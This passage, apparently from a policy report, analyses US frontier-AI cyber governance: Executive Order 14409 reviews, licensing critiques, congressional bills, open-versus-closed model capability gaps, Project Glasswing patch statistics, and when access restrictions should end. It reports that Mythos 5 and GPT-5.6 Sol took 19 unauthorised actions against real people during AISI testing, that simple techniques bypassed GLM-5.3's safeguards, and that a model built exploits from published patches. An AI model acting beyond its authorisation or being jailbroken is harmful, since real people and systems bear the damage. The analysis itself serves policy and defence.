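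Testing also needs secure conditions because the review itself can cause harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's tests in July. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

Excluding open models from the review is hard to justify on security grounds. If officials find a problem in a closed model after its launch, the developer can tighten the safeguards or switch it off, but problems in an open-weight model have to be caught before release. Supporters of the exclusion argue that Chinese developers would probably not submit their models, so the review would delay only American ones. This concern about competition is reasonable, though American developers could still offer their open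 models for a short test.

The exclusion benefits makers of open models, but according to Nolan, some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies outside the meeting couldn't find out whether the framework applied to them, and the administration still hadn't published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### The charge of "de facto licensing"

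Critics including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute have called this a licensing system in all but name. The government responds that the order disclaims licensing and that companies take part by choice. Whether the critics are right depends on whether developers are free in practice to stay out, whether officials control release, and whether a developer that refused would suffer for it.

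Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that people at the leading companies said in May that they were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The companies also had other motives, such as getting security tools to defenders sooner. Just Security suggests that large developers also gain from a system in which they help decide who counts as trusted. A company that joins for that advantage isn't acting under duress. But none of the leading developers appears to have refused openly, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did.

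GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that officials control release. OpenAI wanted to launch the model openly, officials asked it not to, and the broad launch came after they agreed. The government can reply that it made a request and that a 12-day delay is minor. The short delay doesn't show that officials lacked control, because a licence can be granted quickly. One launch doesn't prove a lasting practice, but in December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach.

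The claim that officials would punish a developer for refusing to take part in a review is the least certain. Critics cite the order of 12 June, but public accounts link it to a way of bypassing safeguards, not to a refusal, and the review didn't yet exist. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, every developer saw that officials could take a product off the market in a day without publishing a reason.

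Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon makes the threat more believable. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then moved to exclude it as a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court allowed the exclusion. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The dispute shows what the government can do to an uncooperative company, but it concerned a defence contract, so it does not show that the government would do the same over a model's release date.

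"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public, and probably the position of the few companies with the strongest closed models. The term doesn't describe the whole market, since makers of open models and many smaller developers are outside the framework.

In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". In October, he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

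The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Yet its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". By December they had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. No published rule appears to impose a penalty for missing the deadline, so a company that misses it has to guess how the government will react.

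### Measured against a bank licence

Companies can work under a licensing system if they know the rules. In the EU, someone who wants to open a bank can read the conditions in advance, including the capital required and the standards for managers and owners. The authority must decide within six months of receiving a complete application, and in any case within 12 months of first receiving the application. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicant can challenge the decision in court.

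| | EU bank licence | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Order to Anthropic, 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | No: classified benchmark, unpublished framework | No |
| Reasons | Required for a refusal | No published duty to give any | Legal grounds in a private letter |
| Deadline | Six months from a complete application | Up to 30 days of government access, but no date for public release | None published |
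| Appeal | To a court | None under the order | Narrow court review |

A statutory licence could give developers more protection than a voluntary review does, but the six-month period used for bank licences would be too long for AI. A bank usually applies once, while a developer may release several models a year, and each could be out of date by the time permission arrived.

A shorter deadline raises the question of what happens when the evaluator misses it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time. If developers submitted 25 models a year and CAISI could properly evaluate only ten, the other 15 would reach the public without a finished evaluation. If the law instead made developers wait, the same staff shortage would keep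 those 15 off the market, including harmless ones. Congress could reduce both problems by letting developers release a model to vetted users first when its evaluation is late, but there is no good substitute for hiring enough evaluators.

Publishing criteria is also harder for AI than for banks. According to the same critique, the proposal never defines "severe risk", on which its main duties depend, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still lacks a settled definition of a reportable incident. The tests themselves can stay secret. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing category for newly controlled items to list the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would face the same known limits.

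Secrecy doesn't rule out an appeal. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an American company with Chinese owners challenged a presidential order to give up wind farms near a naval site. The appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer could have the same right, and a judge could review the classified evidence in private.

### The bills in Congress

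By early December 2026, three substantial bills on frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
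| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards and a power to block |

Only MONITOR creates a licensing system in the strict sense. Developers would need permission under it before they could proceed, whereas a power to block requires the government to act to stop them. The difference matters most when officials are slow, because delay holds a model back under licensing but may let it through under a power to block.

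All three bills would move authority away from the NSA. Trahan argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". SAFE would also cover models that companies use only internally, and could limit how fast developers increase model capabilities. Its emergency halting power would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, during which a developer could release several generations of models.

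A standalone power to halt models has also attracted support. The Center for American Progress counts an AI Kill Switch Act among the early attempts to address these problems. The Center would accept a temporary power to restrict a model if Congress added disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a power would suit an emergency like the one officials believed they faced in June, and would spare them from stretching export law. It wouldn't replace evaluation, because officials would need to know about a danger before they could act on it.

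Passage this year is very unlikely. Senators told Stanciuc's outlet in September that they expected none of the AI bills then under discussion to advance. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached a floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

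### Allies and the EU

The June order treated allies the same as rivals, so a British bank needed the same licence for access as a company in Moscow. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether friendly governments could be trusted partners under the August framework. The EU declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments on their own initiative.

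Some allied bodies have had access, including AISI and, reportedly, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. But access agreed with a company lasts only as long as the US government allows it.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. But these powers don't oblige an American company to offer its best model to Europeans, or allow it to ignore an American export order.

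After the events of June, European banks have to plan for the possibility that a healthy supplier will have to cut off all its customers in one day. DORA already requires them to prepare for the loss of a supplier that supports a critical function, but those plans usually assume bankruptcy or a technical failure. The bank in the running example should find out whether its agent can switch to another developer's model, preferably one outside American control, or at least fall back on fixed rules and night staff.

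### Withholding a discovery

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to knowledge rather than to a model. Their research had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret, and they had told the government. According to Hashim and colleagues, the NSA called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

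The companies answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. In their view, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Closing an account can't take back a method or an exploit that someone already knows. Other researchers may also find the same weakness with a different model. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, where she supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research.

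The bank can't check whether its own encryption is affected. Replacing encryption in cards, payment terminals and links to other banks can take years, so the bank needs a warning long before it needs the details. The companies and the NSA could warn it by naming the methods users should phase out while keeping the attack private. Even this warning would help attackers a little, because it would show them where to look.

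None of the government's existing controls fits this situation well. Executive Order 14409 provides for access to models but not for control of research results. Export rules can cover unpublished technical information that a company shares with foreigners, but generally not published information, and the First Amendment makes it very hard for officials to forbid publication. The NSA has faced this limit before. In 1981 a study group that included cryptographers recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers for review before publication. Researchers remained free to publish over the agency's objections.

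## Whether restricting access helps defenders more than attackers

Access tiers, export orders and pre-release reviews rest on a shared expectation. If trusted defenders get a powerful model first, they can repair software before attackers have anything as good, and the bank in the running example becomes safer even if it never uses the model. The argument has four premises:

1. The restricted model is much better at breaking into systems than anything attackers can get.
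2. The restriction keeps most attackers from using it.
3. Approved defenders use their lead to fix flaws.
4. The benefit outweighs the harm to defenders who don't get access.

If either of the first two is false, the restriction hardly slows attackers down. If the third is false, the attacks come later but exploit the same flaws.

### Structured access and differential access

The debate about dangerous AI used to centre on what researchers should publish. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can let people use it without letting them copy it. The paper describes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction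 controls stop users from removing the use controls, mainly by withholding the parameters.

Publishing only part of a system gives users either too little information to use it or enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot without the code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online. Developers also can't recall information once they have published it, whereas they can withdraw an online service.

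Structured access is mainly meant to prevent misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, added the aim of giving defenders an advantage and called this "differential access". It criticised developers for judging a capability by its possible misuse without asking whether important defenders could adopt it safely. The more dangerous the capability, the fewer people should have it:

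| Approach | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Early access and funding for start-ups that protect critical infrastructure |
| Manage access, for medium-risk capabilities | Vetted users, under close controls | Exploit writing for security researchers whose use the developer monitors |
| Deny by default, for the highest-risk capabilities | A select few | A government or developer keeps the model and uses it to test other organisations' defences |

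The last example would let the bank benefit from a test without getting access to the model. IAPS conceded that restrictions can't fully stop determined adversaries, who can use open models just behind the frontier, steal a better one or build their own. It also warned of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use capabilities that developers have denied to defenders.

### How far behind the open models are

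Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as an open one, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gave a similar estimate using a different set of tests. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same.

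| Open-weight model | What it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 months; 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models' overall cyber score | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks | 5 months |

The Kimi result matters most here because Mythos 5 was a restricted model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These samples are too small to show which model is better. A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

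Neither model solved Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every run. The first premise therefore holds for the newest closed models but is doubtful for Mythos 5, only months after its release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The lag also depends on the task. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two outside evaluations in June found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. The gap was much wider for developing exploits. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models used an average of 20 flaws to run commands of their choice on the target, while Kimi K3 never did.

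That gap may be closing too. In August Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. UK AISI and CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 24%, although a developer's own test may not be comparable. Limits on exploit writing protect a real lead, at least for a while, and protect much more than limits on finding flaws do.

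### What attackers already use

Restricting access to a model only hinders attackers who have no adequate alternative. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent tests found similar weaknesses in other models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

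According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the partners' lead over everyone else lasted less than five months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models in 6 to 12 months.

There is much less public evidence about what attackers do with AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen, a consultancy, uses these cases to argue for more spending in its own field. The 2025 attackers misused Claude Code, a product anyone could buy, so a rule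 restricting only the strongest models would not have stopped them.

Such lists probably miss many cases, because a developer can notice an attacker on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but nobody monitors a model that criminals run on their own hardware. No published account appears to describe a criminal attack that used a restricted model. The private forum did gain access to Mythos Preview, but reportedly used it for other purposes. Restricting access therefore seems to keep most criminals from using the newest models, but they still have models roughly as capable as those defenders had six months earlier.

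### What Glasswing has fixed

Project Glasswing is the best public test of whether approved defenders use their head start. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

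Mozilla and Cloudflare could change their own code. Progress was slower in open-source software, where volunteers often have to check a report and write the fix. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but an average of completed patches leaves out the flaws that are still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

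In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks these open-source flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
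| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

Another 30,617 possible flaws hadn't reached the ledger at all. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did the count, called the results damning.

Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard gives a higher figure, with patches for 629 of 5,087 reported findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this higher count includes fixes that maintainers published without replying to Anthropic's report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The ledger therefore can't show whether Glasswing as a whole has failed.

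In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the same dashboard, 208 more than about eight weeks earlier. At that rate of 26 a week, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported findings. Some of those findings are probably false alarms, and others aren't urgent. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

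Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. It could also mean that the restriction worked, since its purpose is to let defenders fix flaws before attackers learn of them.

The third premise is well supported for large companies that repair their own software, but weak for the open-source code that those companies and the bank also depend on.

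### PHP in October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

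Five days later, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation by then. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes an "onslaught" of serious disclosures that month, which people began calling Black October. Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

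The PHP case shows that AI audits can uncover serious flaws in software that people have examined for decades. It is unclear from these accounts whether the auditors used restricted models, so the case is weak evidence for restricting access. It also shows that a leak can end defenders' lead on a particular flaw, even if few people have the model.

### Why a 180-day lead can be too short

Suppose defenders get a restricted model 180 days before attackers have an equally good one. They find a serious flaw in 10 days. The software's maker takes another 90 days to release a fix, and organisations take 120 days after that to install it on every machine. The last machine is safe on day 220, 40 days after attackers get their model. If organisations install the fix at a steady rate, a third of the machines are still vulnerable on day 180.

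| Change | Last machine safe | Compared with the 180-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 220 | 40 days late |
| Find the flaw in 1 day instead of 10 | Day 211 | 31 days late |
| Release the fix in 45 days instead of 90 | Day 175 | 5 days early |
| Install the fix in 60 days instead of 120 | Day 160 | 20 days early |

A better model mostly shortens the 10 days, which matter least. A defender who waits 60 days for approval to use the model loses more than those 10 days.

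Slow installation of fixes is common. Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. This delay is the most dangerous one because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 try to write exploits from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, with up to 48 hours for each attempt. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer.

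The experiment had limits. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000, much of it on preparation. Their attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

If an attacker can do the same in the example, they have an exploit by day 102, two days after the fix comes out. The last machine then stays exposed for 118 days. Extending the lead from 180 days to a year wouldn't shorten that period, because the attacker builds the exploit from the fix and doesn't need the restricted model.

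By custom in the software industry, researchers usually publish details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If users installed the patch at a steady rate over 120 days, only about 38% of machines would have it after 45 days. Withholding the details for longer would help less than it used to if attackers can work them out from the patch.

Installing patches is the step that a rule could most easily speed up, because the rule would apply to firms that regulators already supervise. DORA requires banks to set deadlines for patches but largely lets them choose how long those deadlines are. A supervisor could set a maximum for critical flaws, much as CISA has since 2021 set deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers are already using. The deadline should leave time to try the fix on a few machines first, because installing a faulty update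 everywhere at once could cause another outage like CrowdStrike's.

Lawmakers can also press commercial software makers to write fixes faster. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require these companies to deal with vulnerabilities without delay. A deadline would do little for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. Paying someone to check reports and draft patches would help more.

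Software makers can also shorten the period between publishing a fix and delivering it. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to install. Firefox and Chrome already ship weekly updates, but if a fix sits in public code for a week, an attacker who needs two days to develop an exploit from it could still attack users before they receive the update.

### The US clearinghouse

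Executive Order 14409 also gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien describe it as a hub for scanning software, confirming flaws, and deciding which patches to distribute first. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

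The government does not appear to have published any results from the clearinghouse by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many flaws it has handled or whether it has sped up any patches.

A clearinghouse could do useful work that no developer can do alone. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scan the same program, its maintainer may get three reports of one flaw. The clearinghouse could merge them, check that the flaw is real and send one report with a suggested fix. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, so the need is growing. But a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it, and the NSA's own hacking abroad may put off foreign maintainers. Publishing monthly totals and the average time to a patch would allow some outside scrutiny without revealing any flaw.

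### Defenders without access

Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, when Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Developers have since widened access, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts warn fixing flaws remains the bottleneck.

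A small bank benefits indirectly when a partner fixes Windows or a firewall, but nobody else will find the mistakes in the bank's own settings or in the program its two developers wrote to link the payment system to the accounts. IAPS's example of managed access leaves out small businesses because they may not be able to use a powerful model safely. That reasoning has some merit. Jam Kraprayoon, an IAPS researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, says that access alone won't protect hospitals and others with tight budgets and few security staff. They also need people to install tools that fit their work. For many small banks, a vendor's service would help more than the model.

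A foreign lender may run banking software from a local company that no American developer has approved for access to a restricted model. Glasswing could then fix thousands of flaws without fixing any in the lender's main system. An attacker can examine that software with an open-weight model whether or not the local company has access to a better one.

Open-source maintainers can get some of the benefit without using the models. Since October, Anthropic has offered them free scans of their projects (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). It had been able to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, so maintainers can ask for the unchecked results, which they then have to check themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he went through, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six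 were of low severity.

Independent researchers who can't get a model to write an exploit may have their valid reports treated like false ones. Cornelißen advises software teams to treat a report without a reproducible demonstration as only a possible flaw. Cornelißen's own small project suggests what outsiders can contribute. It reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, after checking each one and attaching evidence. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them, a far higher rate than Anthropic's, though on a tiny scale.

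Approved defenders may rely on a tool that a company or government can withdraw within hours, as happened in June. Shevlane counted this power to withdraw a capability among the advantages of keeping a model on the developer's servers, but it is a weakness in the bank's defences. As a fallback, the bank could keep an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody can change it or switch it off remotely. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched. The bank would have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main agent.

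Defenders and attackers can both use open-weight models in place of restricted ones, which complicates the fourth premise. Suppose releasing a model widely would lead to 1,000 extra break-ins over six months but let defenders who gain access prevent 400.

| Share of the effect that people can get from open models anyway | Break-ins the restriction prevents | Break-ins that defenders without access fail to prevent | Net effect of the restriction |
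|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 | 600 fewer |
| 70% for attackers and defenders | 300 | 120 | 180 fewer |
| 70% for attackers, 20% for defenders | 300 | 320 | 20 more |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the existence of open models doesn't by itself make a restriction harmful. The restriction backfires when attackers switch to those models much more readily than defenders do. That is plausible, because attackers don't need compliance approval and a bank may have rules against running a Chinese model on its network. Regulators could change the result by making it easier for banks to use open models safely.

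### The case for wider release

Critics can argue that restricting access mainly constrains people who obey rules. Mythos 5 was tightly controlled in June, and by November anyone could download a model that did as well on AISI's new networks. In the meantime, most defenders couldn't use Mythos 5 to examine their own systems.

Much of the useful defensive work doesn't need the strongest model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to firms fixing their own code. Wider release would let thousands more firms do so and would avoid sending every finding through one company's reviewers.

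Keeping findings in a queue is also risky, because others may find the same flaws before they are reported. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the company to pacing its reports so that maintainers can cope, but maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If honest researchers are finding these flaws independently, criminals may be too. A small group of approved companies will also check the software that matters to them first and leave everyone else's until last.

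### The case for tighter control

Attackers can retry after a failure, but a defender such as a bank can't install a patch that breaks payments one time in ten. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that this difference, together with slow remediation, lets attackers benefit from unreliable AI sooner than defenders. If so, giving both sides the same model would help attackers more, even if most of its users were honest.

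A lead of a few months is also worth having if defenders use it well. The first partners fixed flaws in browsers, operating systems and network equipment, and those fixes protect billions of people, including those who will never qualify for access. Fixing only some flaws in time can still prevent a great deal of harm.

The length of closed models' lead over open ones may depend on who has access. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. If they are right, wide access to closed models helps open ones catch up, and widening access because the lag is already short would shorten it further.

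Supporters of tighter control also want limits on open releases, and even Z.ai has imposed some. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it can do little to enforce this on anyone who runs the weights privately.

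### When a restriction should end

The evidence best supports short-term restrictions on using the newest models to write exploits and attack live systems. Closed models have their clearest lead in these abilities, and most small defenders rarely need them. The evidence is much weaker for restricting tools that find flaws and suggest patches, because open models are already good at this and defenders still have so much to repair.

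When a developer restricts a model, it could announce an end date, such as six months after release, and extend the restriction only if tests show that open models are still well behind. Under this rule, GPT-6.2 Astra's attack capabilities would stay restricted for now, since no open model is known to have solved Zero Energy. Mythos 5 would be due for review. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos 5 at writing exploits, keeping Mythos 5 from the bank's own testers will protect very few people.
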